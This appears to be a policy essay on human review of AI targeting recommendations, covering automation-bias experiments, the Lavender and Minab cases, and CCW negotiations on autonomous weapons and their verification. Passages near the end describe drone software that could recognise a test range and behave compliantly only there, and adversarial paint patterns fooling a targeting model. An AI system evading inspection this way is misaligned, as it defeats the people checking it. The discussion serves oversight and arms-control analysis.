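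People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew rejected this identification under extreme stress. Telling crews to distrust their computers, which might have saved the Tornado, would therefore not have prevented this shootdown.

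Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official behind the 2023 directive, and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022 to measure both aversion to AI advice and over-reliance on it (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, received advice and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little experience tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most experienced. The survey didn't test soldiers, and it gives little evidence about real experts because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the questions on AI knowledge correctly.

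In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Each participant learned to tell friendly planes from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, then classified ten planes with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most trials, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then offered a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and the participant could keep or change the first answer.

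On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages are of all easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the paper's adjusted estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). Cadets were therefore less than half as likely as the public to be misled, but wrong advice still misled them about one time in twelve.

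Some of the public's apparent bias may have been sensible. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the public got 52 per cent of the planes right and the cadets 77 per cent. With only two possible answers, 52 per cent is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it.

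The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that undue distrust was much more common than undue trust. This conclusion looks doubtful. Each of the 236 cadets saw five easier pictures, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 relevant trials. The comparison uses 516, so it seems to include even trials in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. A cadet who kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice.

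Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain why cadets resisted bad advice better, but they accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, knew more about AI to begin with, and took the survey three years after the public did, when chatbots were common. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-judged trust. But the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so a supplier's exaggerated test results could presumably mislead an officer in the same way.

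### What a survey can show about combat

Random assignment lets researchers isolate the effect of advice, which is nearly impossible in a war. The size of that effect in combat is much harder to estimate, because nobody in the survey was exhausted or had a commander waiting for an answer, and no mistake led to a death. Officers in combat might check more carefully because lives depend on it, or less carefully because they have been awake for 20 hours.

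The experiment probably understated how strong automation bias would be in military use, for two reasons. First, the advice was wrong about half the time, whereas an army would normally field a system only if it was usually right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. An officer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row may hardly look at the next one. Second, participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while targeting software often shows its recommendation first.

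Tests of the software alone show even less about how the officer will act. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that such tests show little about how people use AI under stress, in a hierarchy and short of time, or how they gradually lose their own skills. It adds that many language models are optimised for user engagement, which can encourage deference. A ministry would learn more by testing officers and software together in an exercise with night shifts, incomplete intelligence and a commander pressing for a decision. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so there are few earlier results to compare such an exercise with.

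### Ten times as many targets

If software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors, the review is useful, but 50 wrong targets still pass. If the software proposes 10,000 targets at the same error rate, 500 wrong ones pass even if reviewers still catch half of the errors.

Without more staff, reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of mistakes as the number of targets rose. Ten reviewers working ten hours each have 100 hours in total, or six minutes for each of 1,000 targets. With 10,000 targets, they have 36 seconds for each. In the table, the shorter time is assumed to reduce the share of mistakes they catch to 20 per cent.

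| Proposed targets | Wrong ones | Reviewers | Time for each | Share caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 6 minutes | 50% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 6 minutes | 50% | 500 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 36 seconds | 20% | 800 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 36 seconds | 20% | 80 |

In the last row, the software's error rate has fallen from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. More wrong targets still get through than at the start, because the hurried reviewers catch fewer of them.

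Defenders of faster targeting can reply that not every proposed target is attacked. If an army has only 1,000 missiles, a longer list lets it choose the best-supported targets and may reduce mistakes. This argument is good when missiles are scarce but weaker when commanders have enough weapons to work through most of the list. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites White House figures that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, which is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Many teams shared the work, and staff may have prepared many of the targets long before. There is no reliable public error rate, but even 1 per cent would mean more than 130 wrong targets.

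The same technology also reduces the number of people who might notice something odd. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell needed more than 2,000 support staff, and the corps needed about 20. Most of the 2,000 were probably not checking targets, so scrutiny did not necessarily fall in proportion to staff. But a commander who saves that many people could move a few dozen of them to verification.

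### The dispute over Lavender

Israel's Lavender program is the best-known case of alleged rubber-stamping. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said an internal check of several hundred names had found Lavender wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

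The Israeli army denied using AI to identify or predict who was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its analysts had to examine each target independently and check that an attack would be lawful.

If the officers' figures were right, one reviewer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. This is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and the sample may not have been typical. The reported check could have done little to catch such errors, since a man who had the same name as a militant, or had acquired a militant's old phone, would still have been approved as a target.

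In a brief footnote, Kahn and colleagues call the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect", citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation. They say Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement, but they treat the controversy as outside the paper's scope. Without the army's logs, outsiders cannot establish how long reviewers typically spent or how often they refused approval.

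If the footnote is right, the more important human decision was where to set the score threshold, which happened before anyone reviewed a name. Suppose a program gives each person a score, and the 5,000 people above 0.9 include 250 errors. If a commander lowers the threshold to 0.7, the list might grow to 20,000 people, including 3,000 errors. An officer who then reviews one name at a time sees neither the commander's choice nor its effect on the list. An investigator should therefore ask who set the threshold, what evidence they had about errors at that level, and whether they changed it when the list became too short or too long.

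### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. The Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that an AP investigation found at least one American missile had hit the school. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, most of them children, but other reports give higher figures and there is no final count. The Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

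The best-supported explanation is old intelligence. KEYT, an American broadcaster, reported that evidence of this was emerging a week after the strike, when the military had finished two phases of review. Sources said American forces had believed the site was an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April, but an official said the case needed further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the usual third stage, an intelligence review.

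In September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reached the harsher conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or a blast from the neighbouring base but does not mean that the attackers knew it was a school. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission as calling the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and the attack reckless. The mission also noted that credible civil-society groups thought the most likely explanation was failures of verification, including reliance on outdated intelligence.

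The White House and the State Department rejected the report. The report is not legally binding, and its standard of "reasonable grounds" is lower than the standard of proof in a criminal trial. But the American sources and the UN mission largely agree that somebody aimed at the building after relying on outdated information. They disagree mainly about how blameworthy the failure was.

Several details suggest that a proper check could have found the mistake. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a fair amount of public information showed a school on the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Analysts can compare such images with older ones, but military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had requested a comparison. Without one, reviewers who had the old information would have had little reason to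 doubt it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, adds that the military missed an analyst's note identifying the building as a school.

The role of AI is much less certain, and no published finding establishes that an AI system selected the school. Critics suspected AI because American forces were using it to process thousands of targets, and because the strike came days after the public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. They have an interest in defending the technology, but their explanation fits the evidence about old records.

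Lawfare, a website on national security law, argues that the real fault was a deeply flawed process for choosing targets, whether or not AI was used. This seems right from the public evidence. Old data can mislead a person working by hand as easily as one using Maven. But faster software can make the damage worse, because a database with 100 outdated entries does more harm when a force can attack all 100 in a week.

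Adding more reviewers would not have solved the problem if they all consulted the same record. Suppose that among 100 wrong targets, 60 are misread images that a careful reviewer can recognise and 40 come from outdated records that look sound. A reviewer who spots five in six of the misread images catches 50 mistakes. A second, equally good reviewer, working independently, catches about eight more. No number of reviewers will catch the 40 errors from outdated records until someone obtains newer information.

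Central Command may also have lacked the staff to look for the school. An American official told NPR that cuts by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had left the command with one staff member assigned to reducing civilian casualties (Bowman and Brumfiel, 2026). A larger team might still have missed the school, but one person could hardly have examined hundreds of targets a day.

Investigators may lack the records to tell whether AI contributed to a strike. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. A spokesperson has since told Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific strikes. If so, neither critics nor officials can prove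 whether the software was to blame.

### Mistakes that AI could prevent

People's decisions with AI should be compared with their decisions without it, which are often not very good. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers 20 hours into a firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), he writes that AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

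Ramos still wants people to make the decision, at least in close ground combat. He argues that AI compares its inputs with statistical patterns, while soldiers infer intent from behaviour and context. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. This is a good reason to be cautious about autonomous weapons in a crowded street, but his own story shows that experienced people can misjudge intent too. Three apparently separate sources agreed that day, perhaps because everyone already expected the enemy to be there.

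The practical case for using AI to choose targets is also strong. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours using it because it can examine huge amounts of data much faster than people can. David Deptula, who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, draws the line between AI that supports the decision to strike and AI that controls it. That line is clear when an officer considers one recommendation for half an hour, but much less clear when the officer approves hundreds in a shift.

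Published accuracy figures do not yet show that AI identifies targets better than people. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 report in which Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The technology is changing fast, so these figures may well understate what current models can do. Even a model that is less accurate than an analyst can help if it makes different mistakes. An analyst who misjudges 16 objects in 100 would benefit from a model that flags ten of those 16, as long as it does not raise so many false alarms that the analyst ignores it.

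The safest use of AI may therefore be to look for reasons not to attack. According to the Decoder, some targeting experts hope for an automatic check that would compare target records with services such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. For a fixed building, a false alarm usually takes an analyst a few minutes to review, and a correct alarm could save the lives of children in a school. The main danger is that reviewers will treat the absence of a warning as proof that the building is safe to attack. The West Point experiment could not measure this form of automation bias.

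### Ways to make approval more effective

Training is the first remedy armed forces try, and the cadets' results are encouraging. But those results do not show which part of the training helped, or whether it would help a tired sergeant who never studied at West Point. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective methods make people think critically about the software's output and verify it independently. A drill in which officers have to find the faults in plausible recommendations is much better than a lecture on automation bias. The drill should also include correct recommendations, because officers could otherwise get good marks by rejecting everything.

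The screen can encourage the same habits, for example by showing the model's label only after the officer has classified the vehicle, as in the aircraft experiment. This takes extra time and would be pointless in missile defence, but it is reasonable for a planned attack on a building. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI.

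A display of uncertainty helps only if it covers the part that is uncertain. "Naval base, 0.97" might measure how closely an image matches an old record, but not how old the record is. For a building, the screen should show who last confirmed its use, when and from what source, and should warn the officer if the latest image differs from the one on file. If the reviewers in the Minab case had seen a prominent warning that the walls and entrance had changed, they would have had an obvious reason to stop.

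Where a rule requires a second source, the officer should be able to trace both sources back far enough to see whether they came from the same database. In a large force, software could check this automatically and count two reports as one if they cite the same original. A second source may not exist for a moving target, and always requiring one could let a launcher fire and escape. A commander could waive the rule in such a case, but would have to record the reason.

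Records of refusals are easy to keep and informative. If reviewers refuse none of 1,000 proposals and a later audit finds that 100 were wrong, their approval was a very weak control. A high refusal rate is harder to interpret, because the reviewers may be rejecting good targets. The records should therefore include the time spent, the evidence opened and the reason for each refusal. They should also show whether a superior overruled the refusal, because a reviewer who is always overruled isn't really free to refuse.

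A ministry could measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting wrong targets in exercises. If they catch 20 out of 40, their true detection rate is probably between about 35 and 65 per cent. Even this rough estimate is far more useful than a statement that a human was in the loop. Planting wrong targets among real ones during a war would be riskier, because one might be passed to a weapon, so the system would need a reliable block on attacking them that no approval could override.

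Finally, a force can limit the number of targets it sends for review. Ten people working ten hours can give ten minutes each to 600 targets a day. If the software generates 2,000, commanders would have to add reviewers, wait or drop the least important targets. The cap should exempt defence against incoming missiles and drones, and it should leave room for urgent moving targets, since buildings can usually wait. Commanders will object that a cap gives the initiative to an enemy without one, and this could be true in a war against an equal opponent. But they would mostly drop the targets they valued least, so a cap that removed a third of the strikes should reduce the military benefit by much less than a third.

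## Agreements between states and checking that they are kept

A commander who limits the number of targets sent for review may lose ground to an enemy who does not. Governments could reduce this risk by all accepting the same limits, but each would want some evidence that the others were keeping them. So far they have agreed mostly on general principles, and no government inspects another's autonomous weapons.

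### What states have already agreed

International humanitarian law binds every state, but its rules are general. They forbid indiscriminate attacks without specifying how long a drone may search for a tank or how much testing its AI model needs.

Since 2023, groups of states have tried to add detail through voluntary commitments. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. States that endorse it agree to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses of AI, to test systems throughout their lives, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. They also agree to make their data sources and methods open to audit, but only by their own defence personnel. The revised version dropped the first version's commitment to human control over decisions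 to use nuclear weapons.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits in 2023, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The document from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, affirms human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encourages clear chains of command, testing, training and some sharing of information about national oversight. Only 35 states endorsed it, compared with about 60, including the United States, that endorsed the previous summit's document in 2024.

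| Agreement | Legal force | Who supports it | Who does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHL | Binding, though some treaty duties apply only to members | Its core rules bind every state | The United States and Turkey are outside Additional Protocol I |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | None | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States, Britain, Australia and Ukraine | China and Russia |
| REAIM document, 2026 | None | 35 of the 85 states present, including Britain, France and Ukraine | The United States and China |
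| CCW experts' text, September 2026 | None | Adopted by consensus | Nobody blocked it, but Turkey recorded its own narrow reading |

### The review conference of November 2026

The last text in the table comes from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years drafting "elements" that could later go into an instrument of any legal kind. The group adopted them on 4 September. Its chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented them a week later at a preparatory meeting. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* contains an automatic transcript of that meeting.

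A large majority of countries seemed to support turning the elements into a treaty. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) reported that 163 countries voted on 29 October for a UN resolution urging the CCW to advance to negotiations. Nine abstained, and only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had already proposed negotiating for 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 to produce a "draft protocol", which would be a binding addition to the CCW. A group of seven countries wanted to finish in 2027.

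The CCW decides by consensus, however, so any one of the five opponents could block a decision. On 21 November the review conference gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Jurist reported that the Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward".

The United States favoured voluntary norms. In September its delegation argued that experts still had to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It proposed specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It also wanted the text to separate existing law from new ideas, since states belong to different treaties and a careless "must" could seem to bind a state to a treaty it never joined. These drafting concerns are sensible but a weak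 argument against a binding protocol, because treaty negotiators could do the same technical work.

Russia holds that existing law covers autonomous weapons, that nobody has made a convincing case for new restrictions, and that such weapons could reduce harm in war. A precise weapon might well do less damage than an artillery barrage. Russia also wants each state to choose its own forms of human control. But if each state defines control for itself, its neighbours learn very little from its promise to keep control.

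The states seeking a binding protocol, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, replied that the laws of war were not designed with automated targeting in mind. Austria warned in September that many different national interpretations could undermine the law, and that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would settle none of the open questions. During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist notes that the count includes states merely open to negotiating such an instrument.

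The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules because it fears that the practical limits on autonomous weapons are disappearing. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) pointed to looser constraints on where forces may use these weapons and against what, as well as to swarms and AI in targeting. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

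Leaving the legal form open lets opponents spend two years weakening the wording and then refuse to make it binding. It could also lead to stricter wording, since a government may accept tougher terms while it still expects them to be voluntary. Switzerland suggested combining binding and non-binding parts, which would suit the subject fairly well because a ban on certain weapons can stay the same for decades, while advice on testing models needs frequent revision.

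A majority of the CCW's 128 parties, or 65 states, could also act without waiting by having a conference convened on a new protocol under Article 8, an option Panama suggested exploring. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties ready to negotiate from the experts' text, but a state that is ready to negotiate may not be willing to override the United States and Russia. By custom, such a conference would also decide by consensus. The supporters could instead write a treaty outside the CCW, as states did with landmines in 1997, but South Africa and India both warned against splitting the talks, and the states whose armies most worry others would probably not join.

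### What the draft text covers

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), dated 18 December, sets out the provisions that the experts were negotiating before their last two sessions. The group changed several provisions before adopting the elements in September.

The December draft has one clause on training data, under which states should prevent and mitigate unintended bias "as much as possible", including bias in datasets. The draft has no requirements on provenance, the accuracy of labels or protection from poisoning, so a state could claim to comply after briefly studying bias and writing a memo. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said for the record shortly before the September adoption that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training datasets.

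Under the draft, states should also test their weapons, including through realistic simulations of operational use, but it sets no pass mark and does not require an independent tester. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed stronger wording in the July version, which required adequate predictability and reliability and tests in variable environments. In September the chair changed a duty to ensure that people understand a weapon's effects into a duty to ensure that they can understand them, as he explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A state could satisfy the new wording by providing a manual, even if no operator had read it.

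Both clauses use "should" and apply in addition to a state's legal obligations. In *Box IV* (2026), the Stop Killer Robots coalition asked for the words "in addition to their legal obligations" to be deleted because it wants this part of the text to become binding.

The limits on use are more detailed. The December draft would prohibit using a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. It also says states should restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself. These are the right things to restrict, but the draft gives no figures, so letting a drone search 500 square kilometres for 12 hours would count as restricting area and duration. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objects that the prohibitions largely repeat existing law.

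The December draft also restricted autonomous weapons to military objects, but the July version dropped this. The ICRC wants a narrower restriction, to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These seldom become civilian before the weapon strikes. Other objects can, and the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service.

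The ICRC's other main proposal is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk unlawfully attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, criminals and terrorists. A soldier can surrender in a second, and a model would have to recognise that from whatever its camera showed. This is a reason to treat people differently from tanks as targets, even though enemy infantry can be as dangerous.

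The December draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for human control. Under the draft, a weapon should operate under a responsible chain of command and should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a person's intervention. That would rule out a drone that expands its own target list in flight, but it would not stop engineers from retraining the drone overnight. The weapon should also either be possible to deactivate in time or have a mechanism such as self-destruction. A drone that had lost its radio link could therefore comply by carrying a self-destruct timer, though this would do little to protect people on a bus that stopped beside the target before the time ran out.

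The text that the group adopted in September is less detailed in several places. France said the missing subjects included reviews of modified weapons, limits on changes to mission parameters and the technical features of tests. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how people should exercise control, and Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Turkey put on record its interpretation that references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

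The definition may be stricter than American policy in one respect. Before the adoption, the chair recorded that it depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that can choose its own targets would therefore count as autonomous even if its crews had orders never to let it do so, though American policy might exempt it from senior review. The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means one determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation.

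In September the chair also removed a paragraph that had appeared in the December draft, under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that forces could not use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties, so he left the matter for later negotiations. The deletion makes compliance harder to check, because inspectors can visit factories in peacetime, whereas a rule that covers only use can be broken only in a war.

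### Why limits on autonomy are hard to verify

The December draft leaves each state to investigate incidents through its own "effective internal mechanisms". It does not provide for foreign inspectors, who would have a harder job than the inspectors who used to count American and Russian nuclear warheads.

Two drones could have the same body, camera, computer and model, and differ only in a line of a settings file that makes one wait for an operator to approve each target and lets the other attack by itself. An inspector who examined the model might not even be able to tell whether a drone complies with a ban on targeting people. A drone has to recognise people both to avoid civilians and to attack them, so the same weights could serve both purposes, with a setting that determines whether the label "person" stops an attack or starts one.

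Random checks work much better for parts than for settings. If 100 of an army's 2,000 drones contain a forbidden component, an inspector who opens 50 at random has about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the violation is a setting, crews can change it on all 2,000 drones before the inspector arrives and change it back the next day.

The most informative records, such as training images and targeting records, are also the most secret. Targeting records would show an enemy which of its units the army had found and, by omission, which it had missed.

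| Evidence | What it could establish | What it could miss | What an adversary would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Whether a drone has a radio, enough computing power or a physical lock on its weapon | Which software and settings it uses in combat | Sensors, antennas and weak points |
| Code and weights | Which modes exist and whether a person's approval is required | Other versions, and faults hidden in the weights | Nearly everything, including how to design decoys |
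| Test results | That a drone can do something forbidden | Behaviour outside the test | Range, error rates and conditions in which the model fails |
| Tamper-evident logs | Which mode was in use and who selected a target | Drones that kept no log, and entries that were false from the start | Tactics and targets, but only for the entries disclosed |
| Incident reports | That an attack happened and what it hit | Attacks that nobody reported, and often who or what chose the target | Little, unless the report includes internal records |

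A physical lock is the most promising hardware measure. If a drone's weapon cannot arm without a signal from a separate receiver, inspectors could examine the receiver without reading the targeting code. They would still need to know that the drone's computer could not produce the signal. The lock would also disable the weapon whenever an enemy jammed the signal, so armies would resist it for the weapons they most want to make autonomous.

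An inspector would learn more by reading the code, but only about the copy provided. Someone would have to confirm that the drones run that version, and check again after each update. An adversary who obtained the weights could also test thousands of paint patterns on a computer until one caused the model to classify a tank as a bus. States may share code with close allies, but they are very unlikely to share it with the enemy, whose suspicions matter most.

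A test can prove that a drone is able to attack without approval, but not that it is unable to. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. A drone's software could likewise recognise a test range from its coordinates and block unapproved attacks only there.

Logs offer a better compromise between evidence and secrecy. Each entry could record the drone's mode, the person who selected the target and the image that person saw. A computer would calculate a digital fingerprint from each entry and the previous entry's fingerprint, so altering one entry would change every fingerprint after it. If the army deposits its latest fingerprint with a neutral body each day, it cannot later change earlier entries without being detected. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, provided that each entry includes some random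 data to prevent guessing. After a disputed attack, the army could disclose a few entries, and the neutral body could confirm that they existed before the dispute.

The method shows whether anyone changed a record, but a dishonest army could write false entries at the start or leave some drones out. A jammed drone's last entries may also be lost with it. An army accused of a crime could refuse to disclose anything. That would look suspicious, but an innocent army might also refuse in order to protect its secrets.

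Investigators can report on an incident without the accused state's cooperation, because they can use wreckage, video, witnesses and captured drones. This evidence seldom shows who or what selected the target, as the long dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya illustrates. Timing can sometimes help. If a drone lost contact with its operator at 14:00 and struck a lorry that left its garage at 14:10, no operator could have selected that lorry after it set out. Investigators would still have to show that the link had failed and that nobody had selected the lorry before 14:00, while it was in the garage.

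### Whether an unverifiable rule is worthless

A sceptic can argue that a rule nobody can check is worse than none. States that kept a rule requiring an operator's approval would lose drones to jamming, and could be defeated by states that secretly turned the requirement off. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention supports this argument. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme.

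However, a rule can change behaviour without foreign inspectors. A ministry that has accepted a ban on targeting people autonomously would find it awkward to put that function in a contract. If it did so secretly, engineers, testers and crews would know, and any of them might reveal it. A public rule also gives manufacturers a reason to leave the function out if they want to sell to several states that have accepted the ban.

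Soldiers who have practised selecting each target, and whose manuals forbid the autonomous mode, are less likely to improvise with it. A rule requiring human approval also helps prosecutors, who can act years later on evidence that inspectors didn't have at the time. For example, a former crew member could testify that a commander ordered the approval requirement switched off. Without the rule, that order might be illegal only if the attack itself broke IHL.

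These replies are good, but they depend on courts, journalists and employees who can speak without going to prison. A rule that nobody can verify may therefore restrain an open society more than a closed one, which is much of what the sceptic fears.

Whether states keep an agreement also depends on how much they give up by obeying it. The CCW's 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has no inspections either, yet no army is known to have fielded such weapons widely since. Armies had plenty of other ways to fight, so they gave up little by accepting the ban. A drone that can find targets after losing its link may be much harder to give up. Even binding treaties lose members when obeying them becomes a greater sacrifice. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began leaving the landmine ban because they feared Russia.

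Negotiators can make an agreement easier to check by choosing limits that leave visible evidence when broken. Satellites and radar may show where drones flew, and craters show what they hit. A burnt bus inside a town shows where the attack happened and what it hit, but not whether a person chose the target. If a rule forbids only autonomous attacks in towns, the accused army can reply that an operator selected the bus.

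A rule that kept a certain type of armed drone out of towns, whether a human or the drone selected the targets, would be much easier to check than a rule on autonomy alone. But it would also forbid some careful attacks by human operators, so armies would give up more. That may be acceptable for a long-range drone that can search by itself for hours, but probably not for a small drone that an operator steers by video to a single vehicle.
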